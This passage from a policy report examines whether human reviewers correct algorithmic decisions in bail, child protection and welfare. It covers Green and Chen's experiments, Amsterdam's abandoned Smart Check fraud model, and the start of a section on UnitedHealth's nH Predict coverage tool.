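The government has announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, with a report due in the first half of 2027. The reviewers' most useful step would be to have two clinicians separately assess each person in a random sample of older people, without seeing the tool's result. Differences between the two clinicians would show how much professional judgement varies. Comparing their shared view with the tool's level would show whether the tool gives too little, and to whom. The reviewers could also track how many people at each level soon enter hospital or a nursing home, since the programme has now run long enough to provide those data.

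Australia is extending the approach to disability support. According to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, the National Disability Insurance Scheme is moving towards computer-guided tools that generate a person's budget after someone has assessed their needs. Critics already call this "robo-planning".

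## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct a machine's mistakes

The case for giving Australia's aged care assessors an override again depends on assessors mostly using it well. Officials also work from incomplete information, and two of them may decide the same case differently. If machines make fewer mistakes than the people who check them, more human control could lead to worse decisions. This is the most serious objection to restoring the override, and much of the evidence for it comes from bail hearings.

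### Bail decisions in New York

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based largely on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, fitted a machine-learning model to the records of about 555,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They then simulated what would have happened if the model had chosen whom to jail.

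If the city used the model to decide whom to jail, and jailed as many people as the judges did, crime would fall by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here includes failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider.

The calculation runs into the problem of missing outcomes. When a judge jails a man, nobody finds out whether he would have come to court. The researchers got around part of this by using two facts about the courts: cases go to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. With round numbers, the comparison works like this:

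1. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of 100. Because the assignment is close to random, the two groups of 100 are similar.
2. The court records show how all 90 of the lenient judge's defendants behaved after release.
3. The model picks the 10 riskiest of those 90 for jail, which leaves 80.
4. The researchers compare the behaviour of those 80 with the behaviour of the 80 whom the strict judge released.

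This uses only observed outcomes. It also compares groups with the same release rate, which is fairer to lenient judges. A judge who releases more people will see more missed court dates even if she predicts well, because she has accepted more risk.

However, the comparison shows only whether the model is good at choosing additional people to jail. The simulation behind the headline figures also releases people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved from similar defendants who were released. If a judge jailed someone for a good reason that the record doesn't show, such as a threat made in the courtroom, the estimate is too favourable to the model.

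Judges may also have goals that are not built into the model, such as preventing violent crime in particular or avoiding racial inequity. Kleinberg and colleagues found that using the model could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. They thought the potential gains were large even after allowing for the missing outcomes.

A later study of New York judges by the economist Ashesh Rambachan had a similar result. He estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Because this is a minimum, some of the other 80% may make such mistakes too.

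The objection is therefore strong for decisions that depend on one prediction and have many past cases with recorded outcomes. It does not support Robodebt or the South African bank check, because nobody had fitted those rules to outcomes. The New York figures also come from a simulation in which the model makes the decisions. Courts that use such tools usually show the judge a score and let her decide, so the gains depend on how she uses the score.

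### What people do when they see a score

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested whether people correct a machine's mistakes, using 554 members of the public recruited online in June 2018. They built a risk score like those American courts use by fitting a model to data on 47,141 real defendants who had been released before trial. The model used five facts about each defendant: age, type of offence, and the numbers of previous arrests, convictions and failures to appear. Given one defendant who broke the terms of release and one who didn't, it ranked the first as riskier about 67% of the time, which is typical of these tools.

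Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be arrested again. A random 304 of the participants also saw the risk score. The researchers marked every estimate with the formula

1 − (estimate − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 if not. An estimate of 30% for someone who behaved well earns 0.91, and the same estimate for someone who didn't earns 0.51.

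| Who made the prediction | Average mark | Well-behaved defendants wrongly marked as likely to break the terms |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People who saw the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the score made participants more accurate, but they would have done better by copying it. Only 23.7% of those who saw the score were more accurate than it was. The most confident participants tended to perform worse, and their opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on their 25 cases.

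Participants also used the score differently depending on the defendant's race. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, seeing it raised estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants' estimates were higher than the score for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants. Green and Chen attribute part of this to double counting. The score already includes a defendant's convictions, but a participant who saw a long list of convictions might raise their estimate for them again. Black defendants in the data had more convictions on average, so double counting affected them more.

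The researchers acknowledge that the participants were not judges. A more important limitation for the argument about incomplete records is that the profiles contained only the five facts the model used, plus race and gender, so participants had no way to fill a gap in the record. An official who checks a decision by rereading the data behind it has much the same problem.

A second experiment tested ways to help people use the score better. In March 2019, for *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen had 1,156 people judge defendants and 732 judge loan applicants. One group saw no score, and another saw it as a plain number. A third found it already filled in as the default answer, and a fourth saw it only after making their own estimate. A fifth also got an explanation of which facts had raised or lowered the score, and a sixth learned the true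 outcome after each case.

Making an estimate before seeing the score worked best across the two settings. People who learned the outcomes did not do detectably better than people with no score. Participants did not rely on the score more when it was more accurate in any of the conditions.

The second experiment also shows how hard the task was. Across all conditions, the participants who judged defendants averaged 0.768. About 32% of the defendants in the sample broke the terms, so someone who answered "30%" every time without reading a profile would have averaged 0.781. The score averaged only 0.803. These results are weak evidence about how well a benefits officer would judge a file that she knows how to read.

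Professionals have done badly too, at least at noticing discrimination. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. An auditor with all the decisions could easily find such a pattern, but it is hard to see when reviewing one applicant at a time.

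A score can also change how much weight people give to risk. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, separated predicting how likely a person is to default from deciding whether that risk is too high for a loan. Among 2,140 members of the public, seeing a score improved the predictions, but it also made people deciding on government home improvement loans more cautious at every level of perceived risk. This cut the aid they granted by 8.3%. In the bail version, it increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. An agency that buys a score to inform its officials could therefore make its policy stricter without intending to.

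### Following too much and following too little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the reviewer doesn't notice that the machine has made a mistake. In a commission error, the reviewer acts on the machine's output despite having evidence against it. An asylum official makes an omission error if he doesn't realise that the summary has left out the brother's arrest, and a commission error if he has read about the arrest in the transcript but goes along with the summary anyway.

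Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), a digest of research, describes algorithmic aversion, in which people rely too little on a system after seeing it make mistakes. Kentucky may be an example. In 2011 the state required judges to consult a risk score in every pretrial decision. The score recommended release without a bail payment for 90% of defendants, but Green and Chen report that the actual rate of such releases rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its old level, which automation bias does not easily explain.

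Recommendations can still influence judges who ignore most of them. Albright (2024) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50%. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame, because they can point out that they followed it if the defendant goes on to commit a violent crime.

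The same incentive may work against benefit claimants. An official may get the blame for clearing someone the system rightly flagged for fraud, but rarely has to answer for letting a wrong flag stand. So even a reviewer who suspects a mistake might not correct it.

### Call screeners in Allegheny County

The best evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's errors comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to the county's hotline, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since 2016 a machine-learning model has given the screener a risk score based on the family's administrative records. For a time, a technical fault caused screeners to see some miscalculated scores.

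This gave researchers a natural experiment, because they could later work out what each score should have been. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

Unlike Green and Chen's participants, the screeners had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's history. This extra information probably explains much of the difference, though the screeners were also experienced. A low score stands out to someone who has just read several recent reports about the family.

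The screeners caught scores that had been miscalculated because of the fault. A correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a family, for instance because the county's records contain little about families who use private doctors. The study provides less evidence that screeners notice errors of that kind.

According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, a larger share of the families whom screeners sent for investigation received services after the county began using the tool. The digest's conclusion that people and the tool together did better than either would alone goes too far, because the county never let the tool decide by itself, and whether a family receives services depends partly on what services are available.

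### A randomised trial in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first real-world field experiment on algorithmic recommendations. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for facts such as age and criminal history. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each on a six-level scale, and gives a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A fixed formula then combines these with local policy to recommend cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

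The researchers showed the scores and the recommendation to the judge in 948 randomly selected cases and withheld them in 943. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% after seeing it.

The recommendations had only a modest effect on the judge's decisions and no clear effect on their accuracy. A later evaluation, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), counted cash bail as correct only for people who would have missed court or committed a crime if released on a signature bond. By that measure, the recommendations did not improve the judge's decisions.

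They also estimated what would have happened if the recommendation had taken effect automatically, which required extra assumptions because no group of cases was decided that way. They concluded that the recommendation alone would have done worse than the judge. In the cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, it was for cash bail 36.5% of the time, while the judge imposed cash bail 25.2% of the time.

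This is consistent with the New York study, since Kleinberg and colleagues used a more flexible model fitted to the city's own cases. It means that only some machines decide better than judges, so an agency can't assume that the product it is buying does.

The Wisconsin researchers also tried a language model on the same cases, and it did worse than the judge too. The model predates the study's journal publication in 2025, so the result is little evidence of how a 2026 model would perform. Much of the experimental work on reviewers is also little evidence of how they would respond to a 2026 model, because it dates from 2018 to 2021 and tests how people respond to a number. A language model gives reasons in fluent prose. A reviewer can check those reasons, but they may also persuade her when they are wrong, and experiments with risk scores can't show which effect is larger.

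### How good a reviewer has to be

Suppose a machine gets a share *e* of cases wrong. A reviewer looks at every case, fixes a share *c* of the errors and spoils a share *o* of the correct results. The share of wrong results after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

If the machine is wrong in 10% of cases, and the reviewer corrects 40% of the errors but also makes 5% of the correct results wrong, then 6% of cases stay wrong and another 4.5% become wrong. The total error rate is 10.5%, slightly worse than with no reviewer. There are nine correct results for every error, so wrongly changing a small share of the correct results can outweigh fixing a much larger share of the errors.

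Review reduces errors only if *c* ÷ *o* is greater than (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*. For the same reviewer, the results vary a great deal with the machine's error rate:

| Machine's error rate | Error rate after review | How many times larger *c* must be than *o* |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.6% | 99 |
| 10% | 10.5% | 9 |
| 30% | 21.5% | 2.3 |
| 46% | 30.3% | 1.2 |

In Britain's child benefit pilot, 46% of the flags were wrong. Almost any reviewer who knows something about the family would improve on that, which is a good reason to review flags before stopping payments. But a reviewer checking a system that is right 99% of the time would have to override it very rarely to improve on it.

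The assumed 5% is slightly below the lowest rate consistent with Green and Chen's first experiment. For well-behaved defendants, the score alone was wrong 10.1% of the time, and people who saw the score were wrong 14.8% of the time. If these people corrected none of the score's mistakes about those defendants, they must have spoiled about 5.2% of its correct predictions. If they corrected 40% of the mistakes, they must have spoiled about 9.7%. Trained officials may do much better, but an agency should measure how often they correct mistakes and how often they spoil correct predictions before it relies on them.

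Agencies can also reduce errors with the same reviewer by choosing which cases she sees. Suppose 1,000 cases contain 100 errors, and 200 people object to their results, 70 of them correctly. A reviewer who looks only at these 200 cases fixes 28 errors and spoils between six and seven correct results. That leaves about 79 errors, compared with 105 if she reviews everything. The 30 people with wrong results who did not object get no help, so this approach works best when the agency explains its decisions and makes objecting easy.

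The formula counts every error equally, which agencies shouldn't always do. Refusing food money to someone who qualifies does more harm than paying R370 to someone who doesn't. If a reviewer sees only refusals, the only new errors she can introduce are payments to people who don't qualify, and a government may reasonably accept a few more of those.

### What helps reviewers

The difference between the call screeners and the online participants suggests that a reviewer first needs a source of information that the machine lacked, such as a conversation with the claimant or a document that the database has no field for. Without one, she can catch a calculation error, but she cannot discover that the deposit came from the claimant's sister.

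The reviewer also needs time to use that source and the power to change the result. Asylum officials may not have the time, and Australia's aged care assessors can't change the result.

Immediate feedback on each outcome did not help Green and Chen's participants, perhaps because people learn very little about probabilities from single outcomes. If a defendant with an estimated 20% risk of missing court does miss it, the estimate could still have been right. A reviewer needs a tally of how her last hundred overrides turned out, ideally alongside similar cases in which she left the result alone. Few agencies could produce one, because they don't learn what would have happened to the people they jailed or refused.

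The order of work also seems to matter, because a reviewer who judges a case before seeing the machine's output has something to compare it with. Judging first takes up some of the time the agency hoped to save. An agency could ask reviewers to do this in a random sample of cases, which would also show how often its staff and the system disagree.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

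Ben Green, who ran the experiments with Chen, argues that governments put far too much trust in reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 laws and policy documents from around the world that call for human oversight of public sector algorithms, and found two flaws in them.

He concludes from experiments like those above and from studies of courts that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. He finds the vast majority of the research discouraging. Because of this, he argues, the policies also do harm. A requirement for human review makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt, and when something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the official who signed.

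Twenty of the 41 documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. An agency can satisfy that wording by having someone click a button, much as HMRC's staff suspended each child benefit payment by hand.

Green doesn't want to ban government algorithms or remove people from decisions. He proposes that the institution should have to make its case before it starts:

1. The agency writes a justification for using the algorithm in this kind of decision. If it plans to rely on reviewers, it has to provide evidence that they can do the job and that the algorithm improves their decisions.
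2. It publishes the justification, and can't use the algorithm until the public has reviewed it and a democratic process has approved it.

This approach would have caught several of the failures so far. Robodebt's planners would have had to defend income averaging in public, and the Home Office would have needed better evidence that officials notice bad summaries than its asylum pilot provided. Amsterdam partly followed this approach by piloting its welfare fraud model.

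The proposal also has weak points. HMRC ran a pilot and got approval from a cross-government board, then moved the payroll check without telling the board. Approval before launch protects people only if it lapses when the agency changes the process. Public review may also attract mostly organised groups, and an elected body can knowingly approve a bad rule, as Parliament could have done with averaging.

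Green's reading of the evidence is somewhat too pessimistic. It holds for reviewers who see the same data as the machine, but Allegheny's screeners did notice faulty scores. His demand for evidence still makes sense, because an agency could keep reviewers who can show that they help. Applying the same test to systems with no reviewer would be sensible, because otherwise an agency could avoid the test by removing the reviewer.

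### Whether some decisions require a human decider

All of this assumes that a reviewer's purpose is to reduce errors. The philosopher Christine Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that a human should make some decisions even if the machine always reaches the same conclusion as a human expert.

Susienka begins with relationships that carry duties, such as those between a judge and a defendant or a doctor and a patient. She argues that the person owed the duty is entitled to recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people deserve simply as moral agents. When a decision could change that person's life, this respect requires another person to take responsibility for it and to understand what it will mean for that particular life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. An AI system can produce the same sentence or diagnosis, but it can't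 bear the moral weight, and an official who passes on its output without making the judgment her own doesn't bear it either.

She adds that people who hand over such decisions also lose something, because having to apply a law to a person in front of you keeps open the question of whether the law is good. Compliance officer Colleen Taylor's objections to Robodebt are an example, since she knew what investigating a discrepancy involved.

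The argument explains why a woman sentenced to ten years by a program could reasonably object even if she accepts that a judge would have given her the same sentence. Error rates don't capture this objection. But the argument proves less about most of the cases in this report than it might seem to.

A human official, like a machine, bears little moral weight when deciding an asylum claim in a hurry, from a summary, without having met the applicant. If the applicant is entitled to recognition, the Home Office has to give the official time to read the interview. A rule that a human must sign the decision doesn't provide that time. Susienka more or less accepts this, since she doubts that a power to override is enough and expects officials to use it rarely.

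This argument also has to be weighed against what accuracy is worth to the people affected. If the New York estimates are right, the city could have released hundreds of every thousand people its judges jailed, with no increase in crime. Someone jailed for no good reason gains little from a judge having taken the case seriously. Susienka says that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that someone whose group has suffered biased treatment might prefer it. That makes having a human decide one good among several, so the size of the accuracy gap matters.

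Her objection that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probabilities goes too far. A judge who worries because a defendant has missed court four times is also reasoning from how people with that history tend to behave. But the judge, unlike the score, can ask the defendant why he missed court and take the answer into account. The chance to get this evidence is a reason to hold hearings that doesn't depend on dignity.

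Whether a family has left the country is a factual question, and few parents would feel degraded if software answered it correctly. Sentencing someone, or deciding whether to believe their account of torture, involves judging the person. Susienka wants the public to decide where the right to a human decision should apply, and suggests that it probably covers matters of liberty, health and relationships. A government could partly achieve this by letting people choose a human decider in such cases, provided it tells them how accurate each option is.

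## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare fraud model

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a machine-learning model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The project was a test of the argument that careful design would have prevented failures like Robodebt. The city checked the model for bias, corrected the bias it found, asked outsiders for advice and ran a live pilot, but then abandoned the project.

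The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the text of a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. It attributes the city's caution to a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child care benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm that drew up risk profiles. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

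### What the model was for

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. The investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find more errors. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the stated aim was to protect applicants from having to pay money back, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

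*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, says that after an application was flagged, one employee checked whether it needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third decided on the application. Staff also had training and written instructions to guard against automation bias.

The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal a person's likely ethnic group. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each fact, so an official can see how much a second address raised the score. The city investigated applicants who scored above 0.56.

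### Labels from past investigations

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations of welfare recipients, each labeled as worth investigating or not. These labels are also a partial record, because the city had investigated people only when somebody suspected them. If caseworkers had looked hardest at people with several addresses, the files would contain many errors by those people and few by anyone else, regardless of how often each group actually made errors.

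City officials admitted that the labelling was also open to subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, who heads a University of Amsterdam lab that the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to associate that group with more fraud.

The files also made problems look far more common than they were. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Suppose half the training cases were worth investigating and the true share was 7%. A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1 in the training data. Multiplying by the real odds, 7 to 93, gives odds of about 0.096, so on these assumptions the city was investigating people who had about a 9% chance of needing it. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low and notes that the city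 could easily have raised it.

### Which mistakes to equalise

The city then had to decide what fair treatment meant. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first version of the model. In them, a flag is wrong if a further check found no need for an investigation.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flags as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
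| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted needless investigations to burden each group equally. The model would have seemed harder on Dutch applicants if judged only by the share of each group's flags that were wrong.

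The measures give different results partly because the figures imply that 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants needed investigating. If the city had reduced wrong flags to 13.7% of all non-Dutch applicants, non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for their Dutch counterparts. As long as the two groups differ in how many people need investigating, equalising one of these measures leaves the other unequal, unless the model makes no wrong flags. Somebody therefore had to make a political choice about which measure to equalise. The 47% and 60% are also based on city staff's judgments, so bias may explain part of the difference.

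### Reweighting the training data

In 2022 the city ran the model on applications received between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Although the data left out nationality and gender, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men.

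The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers made the opposite mistakes from the model, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. The standard formula, which Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, set out, divides the number of cases there would be if group and label were unrelated by the actual number. Here it is with 1,000 invented cases, 600 of them Western and half of them worth investigating:

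| Nationality and label | Actual cases | Cases if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 240 | 300 | 1.25 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 360 | 300 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 260 | 200 | 0.77 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 140 | 200 | 1.43 |

Before weighting, 40% of the Western cases and 65% of the non-Western cases are worth investigating. After weighting, the share is 50% in both groups, so the model is less likely to treat facts that are common among non-Western applicants as signs that a case is worth investigating. Amsterdam shifted its weights in the same directions.

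Reweighting doesn't correct any label. It brings the data closer to the truth if the 65% is the result of unfair investigators, but further from it if the difference is real. In the second case, the model will tend to flag too many Western applicants and miss errors by non-Western ones. The city could not determine from the files which was the case, because the same investigators had produced all the labels.

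Ionescu and colleagues simulated the second situation, in which the labels are accurate and the groups really differ. When the smaller group had the higher rate, reweighting raised the share of its cases that the model missed by 6 percentage points. About three-quarters of the apparent gain in equality came from doing worse for that group. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so checking it alone would not have revealed the problem. They had health care in mind, where a missed case can leave a patient untreated. In a fraud check, the other group is more likely to lose out because its members get the extra wrong flags.

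After Amsterdam's team corrected the model only for nationality, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants became about equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that equal treatment of migrants as a whole would not guarantee it for migrant women, or for migrant women in particular neighbourhoods.

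### The welfare clients' council

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. In late 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare clients and representatives of interest groups, and they met with it twice more. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop the project.

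According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council thought that using year of birth as a risk factor was discriminatory, and it objected to using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also thought that processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The 3% figure somewhat understates what the model could find, because Smart Check was meant to detect any serious error, including honest mistakes.

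The developers improved the model by removing age and reducing the number of variables. But the council had asked the city to drop the project, and the city treated its advice as a list of corrections to the model. Elected councillors had even less influence. They heard about Smart Check in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot, and the Green councillor Elisabeth IJmker felt the city was informing them rather than asking for a vote. Ben Green's proposal would have required democratic approval first.

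The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 after an evaluation found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). A newer advisory council has at most twelve seats and reserves at least six for clients or their organisations (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet*, 2025).

### The live pilot

Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in a 2023 pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the city's overview gives April as the start.

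The joint investigation found that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had designed it to flag fewer, and that it was no better at picking out the applications that needed investigating. The bias had also changed direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch nationals. Pulitzer Center also reports that the model wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a difference the city had not examined.

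The city's overview gives a different account of the same pilot. It says the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and calls the bias analysis inconclusive, but it gives no figures. Lighthouse Reports published its data, so its account deserves more trust on the number of flags, although city staff ran the tests for it to comply with privacy law and could not fully reproduce some of their own earlier results. The comparison between the model and caseworkers is less reliable. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, which would leave only earlier applications for comparison.

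Both accounts of the model's bias could be right, because a pilot of this size could show a worrying gap without establishing whether it was real. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The difference is about 18 people, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If those rates were 20% and 24.4%, chance would be a much less likely explanation.

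Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. In early November 2023, De Zwart advised the city to stop the pilot, and later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended it. He said afterwards that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", which is a stronger description than the 22% supports. The city council agreed with his decision in April 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

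### Did the safeguards work?

Amsterdam's checks arguably worked, since the city found out within months that the model fell short and stopped using it. Robodebt, by contrast, ran for four years after a pilot in which most people did not reply. Amsterdam also counted the model's wrong flags and broke them down by group, whereas HMRC's performance figures did not count wrongly stopped payments as failures.

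But most of the safeguards, including the explainable design, the expert approvals and the bias test on old applications, had supported going ahead. The model was stopped because the city measured its results on live cases and an alderman was willing to act on them. This is much stronger evidence for running pilots than for reweighting.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, was uneasy about the decision for another reason: the city went back to caseworkers whose flags it had found to be biased. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. De Koning and others wanted about another year to improve the model. A higher threshold and more cases might have made it better than the caseworkers.

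De Zwart thinks the aim itself was mistaken. He argues that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown the model was necessary enough to justify that risk. He also objects to judging people's future behaviour from data about the past. That objection applies poorly to Smart Check, which estimated whether an application already contained an error. Caseworkers also rely on past cases when they decide whom to suspect.

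A city can avoid this kind of selection by checking everyone, as Amsterdam did until 2007 with home visits to every applicant, or by choosing people at random. A random sample would also supply the missing labels for people whom nobody suspected. But if 3% of applications are fraudulent, about 970 of every 1,000 people in the sample would be investigated despite not having committed fraud.

De Zwart makes a better point when he asks why the city doesn't build a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Labels for that model would be no easier to get, but someone wrongly flagged would get an unnecessary letter instead of a home visit.

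### What public registers reveal

Smart Check's register entry lists the data sources, the human steps and the impact assessments, and marks the model as out of use. It still includes the claimed advantages, among them that the model treats groups more equally and selects applications better than staff do. It gives no pilot results, so a resident who read only the entry could reasonably wonder why the city had stopped using the model. The journalists got the code and documents through a public records request.

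de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, examined what outsiders can learn from the register of another Dutch city, which they do not name. They chose Avola, a rule-based system that applies welfare law to a claimant's data and advises caseworkers on eligibility. Eight people took part, from the municipality, an ombudsman's office and civil society organisations. In workshops, six of them drew in the people, checks and complaint routes that the register had left out. De Troya and colleagues then used these maps to work out how the safeguards could fail together:

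1. The population register holds an outdated entry about a claimant, and Avola recommends refusal.
2. The caseworker accepts the recommendation, perhaps because software that "implements the law" seems unlikely to be wrong.
3. The claimant complains. Staff deal with the complaint as a single case, and nobody notices that others have the same problem.
4. An ombudsman or campaign group asks how often Avola is wrong, and the city has no figure.

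The scenario is hypothetical. De Troya and colleagues did not observe caseworkers using Avola or find a claimant who had lost benefits this way, and they found no evidence of rights violations. But the last step is close to what they found. In its human rights assessment, the city dismissed errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them, and nobody tracked error rates.

The register listed this assessment but not its contents. It described caseworkers as the final decision-makers, but a register entry can't show whether they have time to disagree with the software. Registers are more useful for learning that a system exists and how far it is automated. Another Amsterdam entry in the Algorithm Register, for example, discloses that software alone grants about 5% of applications to a support scheme for self-employed people. Keeping a register can also push officials to review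 their own systems. For outsiders, the most useful addition would be test results and error rates for each group, which a city can publish without identifying any applicant.

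## Coverage algorithms in American health insurance: who appeals and what appeals show

When an American health insurer wrongly refuses to pay for treatment, outsiders usually find out only if the patient appeals, and most patients don't. Amsterdam could count its model's wrong flags because experts rechecked them, but hardly anyone rechecks a refusal that the patient accepts.

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. More than half of beneficiaries instead have Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount per person to provide at least the same cover. The insurer keeps more of that money if it spends less on care. Nearly all these plans require prior authorisation for some services, which means the doctor needs the insurer's approval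 before providing them.

### nH Predict

The best-known algorithm in this field is nH Predict, owned by naviHealth, a company UnitedHealth bought in 2020. It deals with post-acute care, such as rehabilitation in a nursing facility after a hospital stay. It compares a new patient with a database of about six million past patients to estimate how many days of care the person should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. This makes it more like a machine-learning model than like Robodebt's fixed rules.

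An estimate of this kind can be right on average and badly wrong for one person. Suppose 100 past patients with the same age and fracture stayed for 20 days on average, but ten of them needed 40 days because they lived alone at the top of a flight of stairs. If the database doesn't record stairs, the next patient in that situation gets an estimate of about 20 days. Past stays are also an imperfect measure of need. If insurers cut some of them short, those patients appear in the data to have recovered quickly. It isn't clear whether naviHealth corrected for this.

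The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. According to Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025), the plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to refuse coverage without considering patients' health or involving a physician. They also say the tool has a 90% error rate, but that figure is the share of appealed refusals that the company reversed.

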